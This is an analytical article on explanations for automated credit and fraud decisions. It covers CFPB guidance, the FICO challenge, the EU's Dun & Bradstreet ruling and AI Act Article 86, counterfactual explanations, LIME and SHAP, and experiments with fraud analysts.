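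In a second circular in September 2023, the CFPB (2023) explained that lenders using artificial intelligence or complex models cannot rely on the sample checklists if the listed reasons do not accurately and specifically identify the lender's actual reasons. This was mostly a reminder, since the regulation's appendix already warned lenders against ticking the closest available reason. However, the CFPB explicitly applied it to unusual data. As HousingWire reported in *CFPB details legal requirements for lenders’ use of A.I*, the agency expected lenders to disclose the specific reasons even if applicants might be surprised or angry to learn what data had counted against them.

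The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said that its new policy was to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it would not enforce or rely on the withdrawn documents while it reviewed them. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The agency objected that many of its guidance documents went beyond the law, but did not identify any error in the two circulars.

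Lenders must still disclose their actual reasons for refusing credit, because the Act and Regulation B require it, but the CFPB's express statement that an opaque model is no excuse is no longer in effect. In April 2026, the CFPB published major amendments to Regulation B. The core changes listed in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* do not concern the notices giving these reasons, but they affect what an applicant can do with one, since Regulation B no longer treats a neutral criterion as discriminatory merely because it disadvantages a protected group.

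In one report of a reversal, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) writes that the agency issued a "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026. He runs a company that sells risk-management tools to lenders. His description closely follows the 2022 circular, numbered 2022-03, so he may have confused the two. Without confirmation from the agency, it is safer to treat the guidance as withdrawn.

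### What applicants can do with the letter

*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* reports that some analysts consider the notices rarely actionable or consumer-friendly, and therefore of limited practical value. The rules make this criticism plausible, because a notice that lists only "number of accounts" does not tell the applicant whether she has too many or too few. But the criticism is a judgement about the notices, not a measurement of what readers understood. A good test would ask refused applicants what they thought they had to change, and then check whether the change got them credit.

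Longer explanations can be just as confusing. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes two messages that a consumer might receive about one credit score. The first is praise for using little of her available credit, with a note that less is better. The second is a warning that having fewer than five accounts can make her look risky. The messages are compatible, because a person can open accounts without using them, but the consumer cannot tell whether a new account would help because she does not know how the score combines the two factors.

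One possible improvement is to tell the applicant what to do. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) tested the idea with a fictional customer, Evan, who earns $30,000 and has asked for a loan of $12,500. Participants had to tell him he had been refused and choose one of three explanations to send. One type named the change that would have reversed the decision and a specific action to achieve it. Another suggested only a general class of actions. This design can show which message people would rather send, but not whether Evan would manage to raise his income or would get the loan if he did.

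### FICO's Explainable Machine Learning Challenge

The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO) produces the most widely used consumer credit score in the United States. In 2018, it invited researchers to build a credit model and explain both the whole model and its individual predictions. It supplied about 10,000 anonymised applications for lines of credit secured on the applicants' homes, with 23 features for each applicant. The model had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

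According to *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, the competition's aim was to create a complicated black box and explain how it worked, but her team ignored the rules and submitted an interpretable model. Chen, Lin and colleagues describe the entry in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). They divided the 23 features into 10 groups, such as one for late payments, and gave each group a small scorecard. Each scorecard produces a risk estimate, and the model weights the ten estimates and combines them into a final probability. Users can click on any group in an online tool to see the calculation.

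To give reasons for a prediction, the model takes the two groups that contributed most to the risk and lists the two largest factors in each. For one applicant, whose estimated risk was 95.2%, it produced these four:

1. The code for her worst late payment in the past 12 months is 6 or less.
2. She has never been late on 95% or less of her accounts.
3. The average age of her accounts is 48 months or less.
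4. The average age of her accounts is 69 months or less.

The fourth reason follows from the third, so the applicant gets only three distinct reasons. An interpretable model ensures that every listed reason contributed to the prediction, but someone still has to decide which reasons to list. If the designers had taken one factor from each of four groups, the list would have been different.

Chen and colleagues report that their model was as accurate as other common machine-learning methods, averaged over five random splits of the data. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that another entry, from IBM, used just two rules with three conditions each and was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. About half of the borrowers in the data had fallen behind, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The two rules therefore achieved most of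 the best model's improvement over guessing. They would still make about 200 more errors per 10,000 applications than the best model, which might matter to a large lender.

IBM won first place with its two rules, and Rudin's team received a separate FICO Recognition Award. The story of one team that defied the competition is incomplete, since at least two teams submitted interpretable models. IBM's win also contradicts the complaint in Skeptric's blog post *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* that such models did not even win the competition devoted to them.

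FICO's evaluation tested simulatability. Data scientists who knew the field saw the explanations without the predictions and had to work out what the model would predict. This test suits a two-rule model because anyone who has the rules can apply them. The result is good evidence that analysts can follow such a model, but we can learn little from it about refused applicants, who would see neither the rules nor the data.

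Chen and colleagues were not sure that FICO wanted what they had built. They suspected that it served the needs of FICO's customers better than FICO's own, because a company may prefer to keep its formula secret.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation module would make the original model unnecessary, because the explanation would be the same as the model and the lender could use it to make decisions. If the explanation does not fully match the model, it must be wrong for some applicants. In either case, Rudin thinks the lender should have built a readable model in the first place.

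Rudin also argues that a lender with a black box and a separate explanation module has two programs to troubleshoot instead of one, and that complicated systems need more data, which people may enter incorrectly. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be rearrested. It requires more than 130 entries, and if people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. She reports that a model with three rules, which uses only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest equally well.

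Rudin argues that readable models and black boxes usually differ little in accuracy when the data come as a table of meaningful features, as they do in lending. The case for a readable model would be much weaker if a black box were far more accurate. Interpreting a model's results can also help researchers improve it. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The researchers gained more by interpreting the results, which led them to find and correct problems in the data.

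Her argument about perfect faithfulness works best against a module meant to imitate the whole model. A refusal letter explains only one decision. "Your use of available credit lowered your score by 20 points compared with applicants who just passed" can be completely true of one applicant, but it isn't enough to decide anyone else's application. A million such statements, one for each applicant, might reproduce all of a model's decisions and still be impossible to read as a whole. Explanations of single decisions can therefore be faithful even if nobody has an interpretable model that could replace the original.

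A local explanation, which covers a single decision, can be true but incomplete. Chen and colleagues imagine a person who is refused a loan because she has too many accounts, while the same model approves someone else with the same number. The reason may be accurate in her case, but she cannot work out from it when the number of accounts matters. She could find out if the lender published a readable model.

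### Images, text and the limits of simple models

Rudin's position is harder to defend for images and text, which are not tables of meaningful features. She acknowledges that deep neural networks brought large gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. But in slides for a talk at the Philadelphia Fed, she claimed that researchers can build interpretable vision models as accurate as black boxes. She also accepts that some high-stakes task might require a black box, but had not encountered one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Much of the data in those fields comes in tables, so her experience is weaker evidence about programs that analyze photographs or letters.

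Skeptric doubts that interpretable models can almost always match black boxes, partly because much of the evidence comes from Rudin's own group. The post also describes a compromise in which a neural network extracts features from the raw material and a readable model makes the decision. If a lender used this design for business loans, the network could rate each business plan from 1 to 10, and a scorecard could turn the rating into points. The lender could then tell an applicant exactly how many points she lost because her plan received a 4, but not why it received a 4.

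Simple models can be hard to read even when the data are simple. Rudin cites the finding that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, and her team's credit model has 10 groups and 23 features. Experiments are needed to test whether people use such models better than opaque ones. FICO's judges were specialists, so their assessment may not apply to other people.

The features themselves may also need explaining. Chen and colleagues included short rules that summarise the model's predictions. One rule covers 700 people whose "external risk estimate" is below 63 and who owe more than 73% of the limit on their credit cards and similar accounts. The model classes all of them as likely to default. The rule is quick to read, but the external risk estimate is, as its name suggests, a score that someone else has calculated. An applicant who learned that hers was too low would still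 have to ask where it came from.

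## A refused phone contract in Austria and "what if" explanations

A mobile phone customer in Austria, whom the courts call CK, asked exactly that about her own credit score. Her operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rates people's creditworthiness for other businesses. The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) on what companies must explain under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

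American law requires reasons for credit refusals however the lender reached them. The GDPR covers decisions of every kind, but its rules on automated decisions apply only to those made solely by automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which she can request under Article 15(1)(h).

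None of these articles uses the word "explanation". It appears only in Recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding introduction, so lawyers disagreed about whether a right to an explanation existed. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) said that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation, and proposed a kind that companies could give anyway.

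### The dispute in Vienna

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. The company appealed, arguing that its trade secret protected it from disclosing anything more. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had breached Article 15(1)(h). The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did not explain how it had arrived at her score.

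This decision became final, but CK received nothing further. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, rejected her application on the ground that the company had done enough. CK challenged the council in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
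- the mathematical formula
- the value the company gave CK on each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information against other people's scores, calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Richard de la Tour's (2024) opinion as an adviser to the Court of Justice, gives the minimum number of comparison cases as 25.

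There was good reason to want a check, because the information Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK showed a very good credit standing, while the phone operator had received an assessment that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. Even a clear explanation of the good score would not have faithfully explained the refusal.

The Vienna court agreed with the expert that CK could verify the company's account only with all this material. Before ordering the company to hand it over, the court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required such disclosure.

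### The right the Court recognised

The Court of Justice first had to decide *SCHUFA*, another case about credit scores. In December 2023, it held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if another company draws strongly on that score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Without that ruling, Dun & Bradstreet might have argued that only the phone operator had made a decision about CK.

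In the 2025 judgment, the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". It reasoned that the right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it. The company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The complexity of its system does not excuse it from this duty, as the American CFPB had also concluded in its now withdrawn circulars.

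The Court added that a company cannot meet this duty merely by sending a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The expert had argued that CK could understand her profile only if she had the formula, whereas the Court thought most people could not understand a complex formula. They were probably thinking of different readers. A specialist can use a formula to check the company's account, but CK also needs an account she can follow herself.

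For an assessment like hers, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the second question in the 2017 Harvard proposal, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. The Court did not require such a statement, and the press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also states only that such information "could in particular be appropriate". CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary on the ruling, endorses the suggestion as a good method and cites Wachter and colleagues. Their 2017 paper had denied that the right to an explanation existed but also described an explanation that could satisfy it.

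The Court also addressed the two conflicting scores. CK can use her general right of access to obtain the profile that the phone operator received. If it differs from the one the company showed her, the meaningful information she is entitled to includes an explanation of the difference.

### Trade secrets go to a court or regulator

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about someone else, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

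The 2017 Harvard proposal relied on examiners who test a system from outside, but under the Court's approach the authority or court can see the secret itself. This should make it much harder for a company to present a false account, as long as the authority or court has the expertise to understand it. However, the Vienna court had already noticed that if only the judges see the details, CK may be unable to check the explanation or argue against it herself.

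The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not resolve the underlying dispute. It therefore left the Vienna court to decide what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell CK, including whether she could see any of the 25 comparison cases.

### How to search for a counterfactual

In Wachter and colleagues' example of a counterfactual explanation, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have been enough. They hoped such statements would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. A company can produce them without explaining how its model works internally, which avoids much of the conflict over trade secrets and means people don't have to follow an account of millions of interacting numbers.

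To find one, the explanation module starts from the refused application, x, and looks for an altered application, x′, that gets the desired score with as little change as possible. It chooses the x′ that minimises this total:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- **f(x′)** is the score that the decision system gives the altered application. The system itself stays fixed during the search.
- **y′** is the target score. The squared difference between f(x′) and y′ is zero when the altered application hits the target, and grows quickly as it moves away.
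- **d(x, x′)** is the distance between the real application and the altered one.
- **λ** (lambda) determines how much missing the target counts compared with distance. The module repeats the search with a larger λ until the score is close enough to the target.

The distance has to combine features with different units, such as euros and numbers of debts. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by its *median absolute deviation* (MAD), then adding up the results. The MAD is the median distance between each person's value and the feature's median value. A change of €10,000 therefore counts for less in a population whose incomes vary widely. Adding the differences without squaring them also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

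### A worked example

Suppose a lender calculates a score as 2 × income (in tens of thousands of euros) − 3 × open debts, and approves applicants who score at least 5. An applicant with an income of €40,000 and two debts scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the lender refuses her. Suppose also that the MAD is €10,000 for income and 1 for debts. With λ set to 1, the module would compare candidates like these:

| Altered application | Score | Penalty for missing 5 | Distance | Total |
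|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Income €53,750, two debts | 4.75 | 0.0625 | 1.375 | 1.4375 |
| Income €55,000, two debts | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Income €40,000, one debt | 5 | 0 | 1 | **1** |

The second row shows why λ may have to increase. An income of €53,750 has a lower total than €55,000, although the lender would still refuse her. If the module could change only income, raising λ to 10 would move the best answer to €54,875, which scores 4.975. Larger values of λ would bring it closer to €55,000.

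Removing one debt gives the lowest total, so the module would report: "If you had had one open debt instead of two, we would have approved your application." But if incomes in the data varied twice as much, with a MAD of €20,000, the distance for the income change would fall from 1.5 to 0.75, and the module would report the income of €55,000 instead. The explanation would change because other people's incomes were different, even though the lender's formula and the applicant were the same. Similarly, the choice of comparison group could change the main reason in an American refusal letter.

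Wachter and colleagues showed the effect of the distance measure with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. Even this network had 941 weights, far too many to explain one by one. For each student, they searched for changes to the inputs that would produce an average predicted grade. With an ordinary squared distance, the search mostly changed the grade average, because grades cover a much smaller numerical range than exam scores. It also assigned students fractional values for race. When the researchers restricted race to the two values in the data, one of the resulting grade averages was −1.6. With the MAD distance and the same restriction, the search changed only exam scores and, for two students, race.

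### Which change to report

Both statements in the worked example are true, but the nearest change is not necessarily the most useful one. An applicant who can pay off a small debt this month would want to know about the debt, while someone whose two debts are long-term loans would rather hear about income. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals where that helps. Running their search from different random starting points may produce these.

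In this case, reporting both options takes only one more sentence. Choosing which explanations to report is harder when a model has many features. Bordt and colleagues found so many counterfactuals in German credit data that a lender could probably find a true explanation that left out a questionable factor it did not want to discuss.

A true counterfactual can also involve a change that makes no real difference to the applicant's finances. The example score counts debts but ignores their size. If she combined her two loans into one, she would score 5 and get the new loan while still owing the same amount. The explanation would be faithful to the model, but would also reveal a weakness that the lender might prefer to fix.

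The lender's formula would be more useful to her than either statement. She could use it to calculate the result of any combination of income and debts. For example, an income of €45,000 with one debt would score 6. The Court was surely right that a complicated algorithm does not explain a decision to an ordinary customer, but a formula this short would, and the judgment does not prevent a company from sending one.

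### Changes a person cannot make

For two students in the law school experiment who were recorded as black, the explanation was that the network's prediction would have been different if they had scored higher on the exam and been white. This is useless as advice, but it is evidence that the prediction depended on race, which could be the most important thing the student learns. A module that only suggests changes people can make would leave this out.

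A list of practical options should therefore leave out race, sex and past events, but an explanation meant to help someone contest a decision should include them. If CK's sex had affected her credit score, she would need to know that, even if a higher income would also have got her the contract.

A decision can depend on race even if its explanation doesn't mention race, because a counterfactual shows only some of the facts that affected the decision. Wachter and colleagues point out that their explanations never suggested changing the race of white students, even though the same network used race for everyone. They think large-scale statistical analysis is a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

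A counterfactual assumes that everything else stays constant, but some changes bring others with them. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays €55,000 but has to borrow money for a car to get there. She now has three debts and scores 11 − 9 = 2, the same as before. To warn her about this, a module would need a model of how jobs, cars and debts affect one another. Wachter and colleagues argue that such causal models are hard to build and explain, and that counterfactuals can be useful without them. One use is finding errors. If the lender recorded two debts and she has only one, correcting the record would get her the loan without a change in any other feature.

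Treating features separately can also produce an input that could not exist. This problem is worse for images. Searching for the nearest image that a network classifies differently often produces one that is slightly unlike any real photograph, with changes too small for a person to notice. Wachter and colleagues wanted more research before anyone relied on counterfactuals for images.

### When the lender changes the model

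An applicant may spend a year paying off a debt because the lender wrote that it would have accepted her with one debt fewer. If the lender has meanwhile raised its pass mark from 5 to 6, her new score of 5 will be too low and she will be refused again. The lender's statement is still true of the first decision, but she probably read it as a promise.

Wachter and colleagues described a counterfactual as advice, based on the current model, that could "possibly" lead to a better result. The Court's suggestion also concerns what would have happened, so a company that follows it does not commit itself to a future decision. A lender could solve much of this problem by stating how long it will accept applicants who make the change, although this would limit its freedom to correct a bad model.

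CK's case adds a further difficulty because one company produced the score and another acted on it. Dun & Bradstreet can calculate how different data would have affected her score, but it cannot tell her which change would have got her the contract unless it knows the phone operator's pass mark. The operator could also raise that mark without Dun & Bradstreet changing its model.

### Understanding or only satisfaction

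Wachter and colleagues claim that counterfactuals are easy to digest and practically useful, but they did not test them on readers. Their evidence is a set of explanations that their program generated. According to one, a woman in a diabetes dataset would have scored 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3. The explanation leaves out her actual level, so she cannot tell from it whether 154.3 is higher or lower. She also has to know that 0.51 is a risk score and whether it is good news. Testing the explanation on even one reader would probably have revealed the missing insulin level, which would be easy to add because the paper's formal definition of a counterfactual includes the original values.

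The 2021 experiment with Evan, the fictional loan applicant, did involve people but measured only their preferences. People may find a short message with a clear action satisfying partly because it leaves so much out.

A test of understanding would have to cover something the explanation does not state. In the worked example, a reader who knows only that one debt fewer would have been enough can repeat this correctly but cannot predict what an extra €5,000 of income would do. A reader who has both statements could infer that one debt counts as much as €15,000 of income. She would be right, but only because this score simply adds and subtracts points, which she could not learn from either statement. Someone who wants a loan may not care about this, and the better test for her is whether she chooses a change that gets her approved.

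People who want to contest a decision may need more than a counterfactual, which describes how to satisfy the company's rule but gives no reason to think that the rule is fair or that it predicts whether someone will pay a €10 phone bill. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) observes that researchers have mainly treated Article 22 as support for a right to explanations, although it can also be read as a right to object to automated decision-making itself.

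### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act contains a second right to explanation. *Article 86* applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), if she asks, she is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

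This right is broader than the GDPR's in one important respect, because the decision need not be solely automated. Article 86 would still apply if a bank clerk reviewed a score before refusing a loan. The duty falls on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, so a customer like CK would ask her phone operator. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes the GDPR's wording as more technical and seemingly more limited than Article 86's, but CDBF expects that the 2025 ruling could help courts interpret Article 86.

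It is less clear when the right takes effect. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include creditworthiness assessment, according to the law firm Cobalt. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, contains no exception for it. On the wording alone, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

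Article 86 may have little practical effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system legally has that status until those rules apply. A person seeking an explanation could reply that Annex III already lists the systems, and that lawmakers could have named Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it. The second argument fits the text of the timetable better, but the first has some merit, and a court may have to settle the question.

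The delay also creates a problem for deployers. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unsigned guide written before the amendments, says they are supposed to get the information they need from the system's provider, through the instructions that Article 13 requires. But Article 13 is in one of the postponed sections, so a phone operator might owe its customers an explanation before the company that built the scoring system has to supply the information for one.

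Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new starting date only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Read literally, this limit could also cover the duty to explain, so a private lender that kept using an unchanged credit model after December 2027 might never have to give an explanation under Article 86. It would still have to give one under the GDPR for decisions that were solely automated. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

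## LIME and SHAP in fraud review

A fraud analyst at an online retailer has about a minute to approve or decline a payment that the decision system has given a high score for fraud risk. She can also see the billing and shipping addresses, the goods, the customer's approximate location and the card's history. Unlike a refused loan applicant, who gets an explanation after the decision, the analyst could use one before she decides, if it helped her tell fraud from honest purchases.

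*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a retailer whose fraud model scores payments from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves payments that score below 500, about 82% of the total, and declines the 3% with the highest scores. Its analysts mainly review the payments in between, where the model is least certain.

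An explanation module can show the analyst which features raised the score. LIME and SHAP, two of the most common, both produce feature attributions but calculate them differently.

### LIME: a simple model around one payment

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with the example of a doctor whose computer predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can compare this list with what she knows about flu before she accepts the prediction.

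LIME needs no access to the inside of the decision system. For a flagged payment, it would work as follows:

1. Generate thousands of altered versions of the payment, each with some of its features changed.
2. Run every version through the fraud model and record the score.
3. Give each version a weight that falls with its distance from the real payment. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ determines how quickly the weight falls.
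4. Pick a few features and fit a surrogate model that simply adds up their effects. The best surrogate has the smallest total of weight × (fraud model's score − surrogate's score)².

The effects in the surrogate are the explanation. Suppose a fraud model gives an ordinary payment a score of 0.10. A foreign card alone raises the score to 0.30, a night-time purchase alone raises it to 0.20, and the two together raise it to 0.70. The flagged payment has both features, so there are only four versions to consider. If each change halves a version's weight, LIME's surrogate starts at −0.03, adds 0.40 for a foreign card and adds 0.30 for a night-time purchase:

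| Version | Weight | Fraud model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign card, night (the real payment) | 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Foreign card, day | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Domestic card, night | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Domestic card, day | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.03 |

The surrogate's score is close to the fraud model's for the real payment and furthest off for the version least like that payment. No surrogate of this form could match all four scores, because the combination raises the fraud model's score by more than the total of what each part adds alone.

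The attributions also depend on how quickly the weights fall. They are 0.35 and 0.25 if all four versions count equally, but approach 0.50 and 0.40 if the weights fall very steeply. The fraud model and the payment are the same in both cases, and the method doesn't determine which setting is right.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful explanation for LIME to find if the model behaves irregularly even among cases close to the one being explained. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered versions and showing the user the result, a check much like the agreement test in the 2017 Harvard proposal. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting process introduces uncertainty. LIME draws its altered versions at random, so a second run may produce different attributions for the same payment.

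### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players who contributed different amounts. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the payment's score and the base score.

SHAP starts from the base score and adds the features one at a time. The effect of a feature can depend on which features are already there, so SHAP considers every possible order and takes the average. The example has two orders:

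| Order | Foreign card adds | Night-time purchase adds |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign card first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Night-time purchase first | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | **0.35** | **0.25** |

For a model with M features, the general formula for the attribution of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

S is a set of features that does not include i, and |S| is the number of features in it. f(S) is the score when the model has only those features, and the sum covers every such set. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this fraction is always one half, so the foreign card gets ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.35.

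The two attributions sum to exactly 0.60, the rise from 0.10 to 0.70. Lundberg and Lee call this property *local accuracy*. They show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have this property and two others. The first is that a missing feature gets an attribution of zero. The second is that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features.

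They also found that LIME's own procedure produces Shapley values when it uses a particular set of weights. These weights force the surrogate to match exactly the model's base score (0.10 here) and its score for the real payment (0.70). Lundberg and Lee argue that LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb, and that LIME can therefore violate local accuracy, as it did in the example above.

An analyst may like that SHAP accounts for the whole score, but she can easily misread the individual numbers. Suppose she discovers that a domestic card was recorded as foreign. She might subtract the card's 0.35 from the score of 0.70 and expect a new score of 0.35. The fraud model would actually give the payment 0.20, because correcting the card alone cuts the score by 0.50, which she can't work out from either 0.35 or 0.25.

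The difference arises because 0.30 of the score appears only when the two features occur together. SHAP splits this joint effect equally, so the foreign card gets its own 0.20 plus half of the 0.30, or 0.35 in total. It would split the joint effect of the missed payment and the exhausted credit limit in the lending example the same way.

### What it means to remove a feature

In the example, removing the foreign card meant replacing it with a domestic one. A real module needs a general rule for removing features, because most models cannot score a payment with blanks in it. Lundberg and Lee define the score after removal as the model's average score over all the cases that share the features SHAP has kept.

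Suppose a quarter of all purchases happen at night, but half of foreign-card purchases do. If SHAP keeps the foreign card and removes the time of day, the definition gives a score of ½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.50. To calculate this, the module must know how features depend on each other in the data, which is difficult when there are many. A common shortcut is to assume that they are independent. The module would then use the overall share of night-time purchases and get ¼ × 0.70 + ¾ × 0.30 = 0.40.

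The two rules can therefore give different attributions for the same payment, even though both versions are called SHAP. The full definition mixes facts about customers into its explanation of the model. The shortcut keeps those facts out, but it may give weight to combinations of features that rarely or never occur, for which the model's score means little.

The amount of computation is another reason for shortcuts. The retailer's model has 111 features, so the exact formula would require scores for more than 10³³ sets of features. Modules usually work with a sample of these sets. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, avoids the problem by using the trees' structure.

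### The first experiment with fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such explanations help analysts make decisions. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed 1,300 real payments with model scores in the uncertain range. They saw only the data for the first 200 payments, and the data plus the model's score for the next 200. For the remaining 900, they also saw an explanation from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter, another program for tree-based models.

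Every explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it. The researchers chose the payments so that half were fraudulent, which means random guessing would have been right about half the time.

| Information shown | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 s |
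| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 s |

The analysts were most accurate when they saw neither a score nor an explanation. Seeing the score alone made them faster but reduced their accuracy to no better than chance. Adding explanations appeared to restore much of the lost accuracy, but none of the three explainers produced a statistically significant improvement over the score alone. Jesus and colleagues concluded that these popular explainers had a worse effect than one would hope.

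The analysts also went through the three stages in the same order, so some of the gain in speed may have come from practice.

### A more realistic follow-up

Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts. They made several changes:

- About 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work.
- The analysts could escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they normally can.
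- Each condition had 500 payments.
- Two new conditions used fake explanations. One listed features at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of the purchase.
- The main measure was money lost through wrong decisions, as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have produced.

The last change makes some mistakes much more expensive than others. After consulting the analysts, the researchers estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs the retailer $300, partly because lax checks attract more fraud. Declining an honest $100 payment costs $80, since the customer may pay another way and will probably come back. Approving an honest $100 payment is worth $400, including the customer's future purchases. The researchers assumed that the senior analyst would decide an escalated payment correctly but take ten minutes.

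| Information shown | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Average time | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 1.2% |
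| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 1.6% |

This time, the score saved the analysts almost 30 seconds per payment and helped them make more correct decisions, although the reduction in lost revenue was too small to be significant. Real explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or revenue compared with the score. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The fake explanations led to about the same results as the real ones.

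The analysts noticed that the fake explanations were poor, and rated the information much lower when it included them. Real explanations made them more confident. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, but LIME did not make them escalate fewer payments or decide more accurately. Their opinions alone would have made LIME look more useful than it was.

### Why the conclusions differ

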